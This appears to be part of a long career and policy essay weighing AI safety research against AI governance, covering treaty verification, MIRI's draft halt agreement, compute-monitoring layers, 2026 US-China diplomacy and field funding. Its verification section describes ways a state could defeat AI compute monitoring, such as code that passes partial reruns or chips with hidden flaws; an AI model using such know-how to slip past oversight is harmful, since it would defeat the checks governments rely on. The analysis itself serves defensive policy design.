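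Inspections did not stop every violation of the chemical treaty, though. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which inspectors thought they had eliminated by 2016. Later investigations showed that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website, lists three things that may help keep an agreement viable: detecting serious violations, detecting them in time, and responding to them. In Syria, inspectors eventually established what had happened, but for about a decade other countries could not make the government comply. That changed only in 2025, when a new government promised to cooperate.

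Compliance with the biological treaty is also harder to check than compliance with the chemical one. A useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and large plants, while a biological weapon can start from a single vial and be grown in equipment that may also make vaccines. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of biological inspections, partly because it thought that cheats would escape detection while honest companies risked losing their secrets. Countries were again working on ways to strengthen the convention in 2025, but procedural deadlock kept them from adopting a substantive report. Inspections probably explain part of the difference between the two treaties' records, and the nature of the weapons explains another part. The two causes are linked, since governments are more willing to accept inspectors where inspectors can find something.

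### What one more person or dollar could add

Even if past treaties achieved a great deal, an extra person working on nuclear treaties may achieve little now. In a 2024 profile of nuclear war, 80,000 Hours tried to estimate the scale and neglectedness of the problem. It put the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50%, but the chance that one would cause an existential catastrophe at about 0.01%.

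According to the profile, the explosions alone could not kill everyone. An 800-kiloton warhead kills nearly everyone within 2.5 km, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Covering the world's 3.5 million square kilometres of urban land would take 175,000 such warheads, more than 14 times as many as exist. A more plausible route to extinction is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

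Scientists disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. For a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small warheads, Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues predict cooling of about 1 to 2°C, while researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, predict at most 0.5°C. But even Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a study of a far larger war, estimated a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 that such a war would leave no survivors.

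The 0.01% figure has critics on both sides. The estimates that 80,000 Hours collected range from 0.005% to 1%, and some cover only extinction while others include lasting damage to humanity's prospects. One reader thought even the profile's low figures were probably too high. Another argued that the profile was too hopeful about places such as New Zealand, which could grow enough food in a nuclear winter but imports all the refined fuel for its tractors. Others objected to treating nuclear war and AI as separate risks, because AI could make nuclear war more likely and an AI disaster could take the form of a nuclear war. These objections make the figure very uncertain, but most of them do not show that it should be close to the risks that many researchers assign to AI.

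80,000 Hours estimated that about $1 billion a year, adjusted for quality, is spent on reducing nuclear risk. It guessed that governments spend around $10 billion, but counted only a tenth of that because most of it goes towards stopping terrorists and more countries from getting the weapons rather than preventing a large war. Philanthropic spending fell from around $50 million a year to about $30 million after the MacArthur Foundation, the largest donor, decided to leave the field. The foundation paid out its last grants in 2023.

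The field looks 33 times more neglected if only philanthropy is counted, because an extra $1 million is 3.3% of $30 million but 0.1% of $1 billion. There is some reason to consider philanthropy separately, since private donors can fund work that governments avoid, such as criticism of their own weapons programmes. But doubling a $30 million budget would almost certainly solve less of the problem than doubling a $1 billion one, which cancels much of the apparent advantage of the field being neglected.

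80,000 Hours also thought there was about a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. With 8.2 billion people alive, that comes to at least 82 million expected deaths. If doubling the $1 billion would remove a tenth of this risk, an extra $1 million a year would remove about 0.01% of it. Over 75 years, that would cost $75 million and save about 8,200 lives on average, or one for about every $9,000. The reader who thought the risk figures too high estimated the expected deaths at 0.00136% of the world's population a year, which is about a tenth as many over the same period. That estimate raises the cost to roughly $90,000 a life.

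The assumption about doubling is the weakest part of this calculation. With no negotiations under way, a new treaty expert may have nothing to negotiate for years. 80,000 Hours therefore also suggested smaller aims, such as preventing accidents and keeping the most dangerous new weapons out of service. It cited the American government's decision not to build a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines as a possible success, but Congress later told the Pentagon to develop the missile anyway. On the other hand, most of the important agreements to cut arsenals came within a few years of Gorbachev taking power, and people who had spent the early 1980s preparing for talks were suddenly in demand.

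The result is very different for someone who cares mainly about existential risk. If nuclear weapons pose a 0.01% existential risk, the same $75 million lowers it by about one in 100 million. If AI poses a 10% existential risk and the same money removed the same share of it, the reduction would be a thousand times larger. This gives such a person a strong reason to choose AI over nuclear weapons, but not to prefer research to treaties, because a treaty on AI would also address the larger risk.

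## Whether an AI agreement could be reached and checked

A treaty on AI can lower the risk only if governments want one and can check whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear rivals have sometimes met both conditions. Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make an agreement on AI harder, while others make it easier.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on an agreement |
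|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly companies, above all in the United States and China | Mixed: two countries matter most, but they have to restrain their own companies |
| Commercial value | A warhead earns nothing | The same chips and methods earn a great deal | Harder |
| What outsiders can see | Missiles, test explosions, radioactive material | Large data centres, but not what the chips are computing | Mixed |
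| Speed of change | A bomb needs much the same material as it did decades ago | The computing needed for a given ability falls every year | Harder |
| The danger | A weapon that works as intended | Partly a weapon, partly an accident that would also hurt its builder | Easier for the accident |

AI's commercial value is probably the largest obstacle to an agreement. A government that scraps a warhead loses some military power but no exports or tax revenue. The NPT could also let countries keep their nuclear power stations, because inspectors can tell ordinary reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it. An AI treaty would have to limit the more capable general models that companies want to sell. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that lobbyists turned the US Congress away from regulation by warning that strict rules would hand America's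 lead to China.

A large training run is fairly easy to notice because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but it is much harder to see what the chips are doing. A finished model is a file, so inspectors cannot confirm that a company has deleted every copy, whereas they could watch the superpowers destroy their missiles. An agreement is therefore easier to check before anyone has built a dangerous system than afterwards.

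The most hopeful difference is that nobody wants to lose control of an AI. Suppose a government is deciding whether to keep an agreement or secretly build a superintelligence. It values keeping the agreement at 0, success at 1 and a disaster at −*L*, and it thinks a disaster has probability *d*. Cheating looks worthwhile if:

*d* < 1 ÷ (1 + *L*)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as success is good, a government will cheat on a treaty when it thinks the risk of disaster is below 10%. Two governments with the same values could disagree about a treaty because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. Safety research that settles such a disagreement would help diplomacy even if it produced no safety method. The calculation leaves out the rival, though. A government that expects the other side to cheat gains less from holding back, because the disaster may happen anyway.

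This common interest does not extend to AI that does exactly what a general wants. An army that expects an advantage from autonomous weapons has the same reason to keep them as to keep its missiles.

### What MIRI's draft would require

MIRI's draft agreement shows what a complete halt would involve. It limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
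- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

These limits are low enough that nobody could train another general model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models, and the draft would still allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

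The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. With 16 chips, reaching the upper limit would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

The same chips would reach the lower limit in 18 days. A small laboratory could therefore train smaller models in secret, but it would need far longer to break the main ban.

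This margin shrinks as algorithms improve. MIRI relies on an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years, the same ability would need a 27th of the computing, so the 16 chips could take under ten weeks to match a model that would once have taken them five years. To keep the rule equally strict, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and MIRI doubts that anyone could or should monitor those.

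This is why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs. MIRI calls the research ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but sees no alternative. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. When a developer trains a medium-sized model, inspectors would check that it used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

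The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Each could gather its own evidence about the other. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption and surprise inspections. Inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do more of the monitoring.

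Enforcement starts with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these fail, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a dangerous project, which MIRI compares to past interventions against weapons programmes. MIRI expects that a country would achieve little by stopping alone. If the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

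MIRI concedes that the halt would give up useful AI and America's lead, would cost industry and investors money, and might expose secrets to inspectors. It also concedes that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but answers that a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would be a far greater threat to freedom. MIRI admits that the political will does not exist, and suggests starting with openness and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions in stages.

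MIRI's draft agreement may already be too permissive. It mainly controls training, and MIRI warns that once a developer has trained a model that can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use it. AI systems do much more of that research now than when MIRI wrote the draft. An agreement signed now would probably need stricter checks on how people run models, which would intrude further into ordinary business.

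### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, asked whether states could check rules on AI without stealing each other's models. Inspectors would have to answer four questions:

1. Did the developer produce the declared model in the way it described?
2. Does the model meet the rules, for example by passing a test of whether it helps people make weapons?
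3. Does the declared work account for everything that the known data centres did?
4. Is anyone hiding other data centres or large collections of chips?

They describe six largely independent ways to find out, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it observes | How a violation would show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records that each chip keeps of its own activity | The records do not match the declared program | Some features are common; making them secure against a hostile state needs research |
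| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The traffic does not fit the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical signs of how hard the chips are working | The chips did more work than the developer declared | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Somebody reports it | Ready to introduce |
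| Interviews | What staff say when inspectors question them | Their accounts conflict | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Communications, computers and human sources | An agency finds evidence of a secret project | In use for other purposes |

The sensor layer takes two steps. Inspectors first rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same result. Then they compare the total declared work with what the chips must have done, judging by their electricity use. If the declared total is too small, the developer may have run something else. But a skilled developer could write code that passes the partial rerun and still does forbidden work, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such code among the unsolved problems.

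The comparison also has to be precise. A site that runs 10,000 chips like the H100 for 90 days at 40% of their capacity performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A training run at MIRI's upper limit would be only 3% of that, so inspectors could miss it if their estimate is off by 5%. Baker and colleagues considered projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but MIRI wants to ban smaller ones too. Their methods would fit a treaty that allows big training runs under agreed conditions better than one that forbids nearly all of them.

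The chip layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a country would have to trust whoever made the chips. A manufacturer could build in a hidden flaw that lets its own government falsify the records. Network taps partly avoid this problem because both sides can examine the devices before installation. Engineers could also add some versions to chips already in use.

The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends on how many people it needs and how loyal they are. If 200 people work on it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Whistleblowing will become a weaker check as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer staff.

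Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. The three layers that rely on people would, on their own, all miss it one time in eight. Those three may also fail together, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence undermines both whistleblowing and interviews.

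Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in such checks. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. For now, the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the others. The remaining work includes making tamper-proof cases for servers and finding ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

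Even perfect inspections would establish only that a developer had followed the rules. Someone would still have to show that a limit on training, or a passing score on a safety test, keeps people safe. Verification therefore depends on the same methods of measurement as safety research, and those methods are still being developed.

Inspections can also do harm by exposing trade secrets or giving a few officials control over everyone's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to very large projects, analysing the data confidentially and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

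### What governments have agreed so far

None of the main international statements on AI from autumn 2026 limits how powerful a system may be. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China went as far as agreeing to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs but noted that some experts still thought the steps important.

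A treaty would need to define its subject, but the United States and China use different names for it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government an "AI" dialogue. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so an American promise about superintelligence could cover an ordinary chatbot. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

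US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The incident channel requires less of him because, like a nuclear hotline, it serves both sides without either having to give anything up. However, it works only if a government hears about an accident and is willing to admit it.

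After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He told an interviewer that no major operation should start without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pledge would be very hard to check, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in ten seconds is technically involved, and a software update could remove the officer without any change visible by satellite. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

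Other countries have agreed to more in writing. The Paris Call of 9 November commits developers to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut models down, including during training. The developers also promise to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories want common methods for evaluating models and faster warnings about serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, among them France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

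*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The text sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The signatories also committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, but left open whether this cooperation needs a new mechanism. The commitments on testing could still produce methods that a later treaty needs, and they apply to several of the companies whose work matters most.

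On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That timetable is very fast for the UN. Britain wants to take international norms on AI to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l'IA*, 2026). Some American legislators want to go much further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence, with a new government department to police the industry. The US could pass such a law without waiting for China, but Chinese companies would not be bound by it.

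The United States has also acted alone to restrain China. In November the Commerce Department extended its controls on advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

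Controls like these don't need China's agreement and can have a large effect. But they slow only one side, and they may make a later agreement harder to check. MIRI's plan for tracking new chips relies on a few companies making nearly all of them. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain without help from Western manufacturers.

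### Profits, hidden progress and great powers

Sceptics doubt that a government would give up the economic gains from AI for a risk that many of its advisers dispute. Supporters reply that a treaty need not ban AI. MIRI's draft would allow existing systems, and the slowdown in *AI 2040* would let companies keep improving them. Both proposals would still have an economic cost, because companies and investors want the more capable systems that come next. A government will accept that cost only if it takes the danger seriously, and it may need evidence from safety research to do so.

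Baker and colleagues argue that if American officials could check how a foreign customer uses its chips, they could allow sales that they now forbid to whole countries. Chip companies would then have a commercial reason to support verification research, even while a treaty on superintelligence remained out of reach.

Hidden progress in algorithms is a harder problem because researchers can develop an idea on paper or with a few chips, which monitoring of power use would not detect. MIRI replies that few people can do such work and that governments could keep watch on them. This might stop a large team, but it is less likely to stop a small group with a good idea. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary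 progress. A treaty might therefore work for several years and then fail with little warning.

Nobody can force the United States or China to keep a treaty. Sanctions might restrain a smaller country, but an attack on a great power's data centres could start a nuclear war. As with limits on missiles, an agreement between the two would have to rest on each side's threat to start building again if the other cheats. That threat works only if cheating is detected before it brings a decisive advantage.

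A country might have only weeks to respond if another broke the agreement. Suppose a country keeps a million H100-class chips in monitored data centres and then expels the inspectors. The other country would know at once that something was wrong, but at 40% of capacity the chips could complete 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's upper limit, in 29 days. MIRI acknowledges this danger and notes that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. It chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, which makes its draft easier to accept but less secure.

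In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) answer pessimism about an AI agreement by pointing out that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, so they have seen some of this work succeed. But that treaty did not ask its members to give up one of their fastest-growing industries, as an AI agreement might.

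Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. If so, engineers should have the tools for checking an agreement ready beforehand, because a government in a crisis can change its policy in days but cannot design, build and test a secure network tap that quickly. Companies and AI safety institutes could start testing such devices in their own data centres, and let outside experts try to defeat them, without waiting for a treaty.

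## Who is well placed for which work now

Safety methods, inspection devices and agreements all need people. Where one more person would help most depends partly on how many already work on each and which skills are scarce.

### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. In January 2023, 80,000 Hours' *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI* also estimated a total of 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000, and put about three quarters of the 400 in technical research.

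In the three-factor formula, neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person raises the effort:

| Year | Technical staff | One more adds | Non-technical staff | One more adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 0.33% | 100 | 1% |
| 2025 | 600 | 0.17% | 500 | 0.2% |

On these figures, governance had a third as many people as technical research in 2022 and only slightly fewer in 2025. The change was probably smaller. Another version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the growth of non-technical work at about 30% a year, which would mean about 230 people in 2022 rather than 100. Even so, people can no longer favour governance on the grounds that hardly anybody works on it.

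The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. Readers objected that this misses university researchers and companies that don't describe their work as AI safety. The method can also overcount. A member of one Cambridge centre, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list includes one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

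The largest uncertainty is the number of safety staff at the AI companies. The list has 85 in technical roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), and gives Olson's count as roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Using her figure instead of the list's would raise the technical total to about 900, though some of the difference may be recent hiring, and it is unclear what she counted as safety work.

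Funding has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders, whose totals come to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses based on public statements, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is especially uncertain because the foundation has not published a list of its AI grants.

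More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund does not divide its totals between research and governance, but these figures suggest that research gets a large share. Governance also has donors, including Anthropic (2026), which has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards.

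The expected $1.85 billion is about 60 times what philanthropists were recently spending on nuclear risk. It comes to $1.7 million for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count, or more than $500,000 each even if the field has since tripled. Some of it pays for computing power, but a good applicant is now less likely to be turned away for lack of funds. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

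### What employers say they lack

MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Many organisations therefore hired only people who could work with little guidance, and gave more weight to a reference from a colleague they knew than to publications or interviews. In governance, where MATS did fewer interviews, the main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and experience inside government.

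Other employers are short of non-research staff. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) is about "generalists", meaning people who run operations, build organisations or manage research programmes. It draws on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from groups working on governance or on building up the field. Several participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One reader doubted that weeks would be enough. One research organisation said it had already solved its hiring problem through a referral.

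Grantmakers are also scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have a reason to play up their vacancies, but the sums make the claim believable.

Training programmes do not match these needs well. Research fellowships in technical safety and policy are expected to have 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in programmes for other roles. The interviews suggest that the field has more junior researchers than its senior researchers can supervise, but experienced engineers who can manage others are still in demand.

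People with the missing experience also find it hard to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Employers who rely on personal connections to hire may therefore be causing part of the shortage they report.

### An adviser who changed his mind

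In June 2022 an author called tlevin urged more people early in their careers to try technical safety research for a few months. He was writing on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought only 100 to 200 people did such research full-time. He argued that people can't know whether they would be very good at something until they try it, so they should begin with whatever would matter most if they succeeded. He put research first because he thought policy work would help only if researchers eventually solved the technical problem.

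He pointed out that adding 0.01% to the world's safety research is worth more than adding 0.1% to its policy work if the research is over ten times as valuable. The factor of ten was an assumption, though.

In May 2023 he withdrew the conclusion. He now wrote that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance through research, policy work or advocacy, except those with outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. His main reason was that governance now seemed more tractable than he had thought, and alignment less so.

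He still wanted people to consider the most important work first and rule it out only if they had good reason to think their own strengths outweighed the difference in importance. In the earlier example, the engineer should switch to policy when a unit of policy work is worth more than 2.5 units of research. If tlevin's estimate of that ratio rose from 2 to 3, he would advise the engineer to switch, even though the engineer's abilities had not changed.

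His note gave no detailed evidence. Since then, politicians have started paying much more attention to AI risk but have yet to agree on international limits. Far more people also work on governance now than when he changed his mind. His reversal is a poor reason to choose governance today, though it does give people good reason to keep checking their estimates of tractability.

A critic had already persuaded him to soften his advice that people heading for policy first study AI safety in depth. The critic argued that this takes time away from learning about policy, and that a few months of teaching oneself machine learning could even do harm.

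### Five kinds of work and the way into each

The time it takes to enter a field matters more if powerful AI is close. One of tlevin's readers suggested assuming a fixed chance each year that AI arrives and makes later work pointless. If that chance is *h*, and a person trains for *T* years before doing anything useful, the share of their useful working time that remains is:

(1 − *h*)ᵀ

If the useful time left shrinks by 5% a year, five years of training leaves 77% of it, and if it shrinks by 20% a year, they leave 33%. To match a one-year route, the five-year route would have to make the person about 1.2 times as productive in the first case and 2.4 times in the second. Nobody has good figures for how long it takes to enter each kind of work, but the differences are large enough to affect the choice.

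Research and engineering suit people who can program, know machine learning and have what employers call research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones. Many people enter through fellowships of about three months. Some employers told MATS that this is too short to show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Engineers who build safety measures into a company's products usually need years of industry experience, and companies often fill those jobs from existing staff. Funders are also trying to attract people from other technical fields. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to help start an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

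Technical governance is technical work that supports rules and agreements, and engineers can often enter it with the skills they already have. *Techies Wanted*, a guide for people with technical backgrounds, lists chip design, cryptography and computer security among the skills useful for monitoring AI chips. Testing models for dangerous abilities requires programming and good experimental design.

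The guide also describes work that makes a rule easier to obey. Suppose a government restricts who may hold a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers outside the company could then no longer study the model directly. Software that lets them run experiments without receiving the weights would partly solve this problem, and might win over people who would otherwise oppose the rule. Many technical people have moved into this field. The 2025 count includes 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

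Advising officials requires less technical depth and more patience. *Techies Wanted* argues that many technical people rule out policy too quickly, because most of the roles it covers need neither an extensive political background nor unusual social skills. A think tank may be satisfied with a computer science degree with a couple of AI courses, or two years at a machine learning start-up. According to a second-hand story in the guide, a simple technical fact changed one influential policymaker's position. After learning that people can modify a finished model for a small fraction of what it cost to train, the policymaker began to favour restrictions on releasing some models openly.

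Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy, and that much of this can be learned only on the job. The guide can still be right, because an engineer may get hired without political knowledge but need it to be useful. Some jobs also have requirements that study cannot meet. Most posts in the US executive branch are open only to citizens, and a congressional aide has to work comfortably among partisans.

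Senior scientists can advise governments without changing jobs. Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that when the 2026 edition came out, he said several dangers had been only theoretical until that year. Few engineers have his standing, but such reports also need people to check the evidence.

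Negotiation is the hardest of the five for an engineer to enter. *Techies Wanted* recommends international work to people who combine knowledge of AI with diplomatic skill, languages and an understanding of how countries compete over AI, but warns that the work is slow. There are few positions because governments have only begun to talk about AI. Technical people can more realistically advise a delegation, as physicists did in the talks on nuclear testing, and some can do so from their home country. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years has little reason to start training as a diplomat, but experienced diplomats would do well to learn about AI.

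Several well-known researchers have taken up campaigning. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI now appeal to the public too.

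Building a mass movement for AI safety rewards experience of organising and speaking plainly, which engineers may not have, and it takes more than prominent supporters. John Sherman, who now campaigns full-time, spent decades in television and says he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years ago. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that a protest in San Francisco in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It argues that the field has relied too much on a small group of experts and should join forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, says Congress will act on AI one way or another, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the law.

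The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the plan. He thinks a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will end up dropping existential risk, and he fears that a badly run campaign would waste the field's main asset, its reputation for expertise. Both sides can cite a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Campaigners may need allies to get the subject discussed at all, but those allies may care little about it when legislators start to bargain.

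A scientist can choose a role without settling this dispute. Scientists contribute most when people trust their technical judgement, and they could lose that trust by campaigning on subjects they know little about. Organisers contribute by bringing in large numbers of supporters, which doesn't require a computer science degree.

### What automation changes

AI systems are taking over research tasks whose results a computer can check. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers all of its research, not only safety, and people still supervised the work. Even half that figure would be a large increase in six months.

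The people MATS interviewed before that rise already expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior staff to run experiments. They found that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code and tell the system how to fix it. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. MATS had not formally checked how its 2024 forecasts turned out, so the timing is uncertain.

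Suppose a researcher spends 80% of each project running experiments and 20% deciding what to test and judging the results. If AI takes over the experiments, the researcher can direct five projects in the time that one used to take:

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

Each hour of good judgement then produces five times as much, but someone with poor judgement would get five bad projects. This assumes that there is enough computing power and that checking an AI's work takes no longer than checking one's own. The second assumption may be false for a system that is good at producing convincing mistakes.

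For the engineer in the earlier example, research output would rise from 10 units to 50. If AI also doubled the engineer's policy output from 4 units to 8, a unit of policy would have to be worth 6.25 units of research, instead of 2.5, for a move to policy to make sense. Automation can therefore be a reason to stay in research.

But the value of policy may rise too. If every safety team produces five times as many results, companies may leave more of them unused, and getting companies to adopt existing results will then matter more than producing another one. The same AI tools also speed up the development of more powerful systems, which leaves less time to reach an agreement. Whether an engineer should move depends on which of these effects is larger, and nobody has measured that.

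Political work is also exposed to automation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Someone whose main talent is writing convincing leaflets now has to compete with AI that is cheap to use.

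Persuasive text may become less effective as it becomes more common. Employers interviewed for the article on generalists said AI had made good applications so easy to write that they could no longer tell from the text who thinks clearly. They already hired most often through personal connections. Officials who receive thousands of excellent letters may likewise turn to people they know. A minister also needs advisers who can be held accountable for their advice, and a treaty still needs an official with the authority to sign it. These parts of politics will probably remain human for longer than speechwriting, but they depend on trust that takes years to build.

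Automation gives a senior researcher with good judgement more reason to stay in technical research, because each of their decisions now directs more work. A junior engineer who is best at carrying out other people's plans has the strongest reason to change course, but could do so without leaving technical work. The engineer could learn to design and check AI-run experiments, or build the inspection devices that an agreement would need. Some of those devices must be physically built and tested, which AI cannot yet do by writing code.

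### Whether to work inside a frontier company

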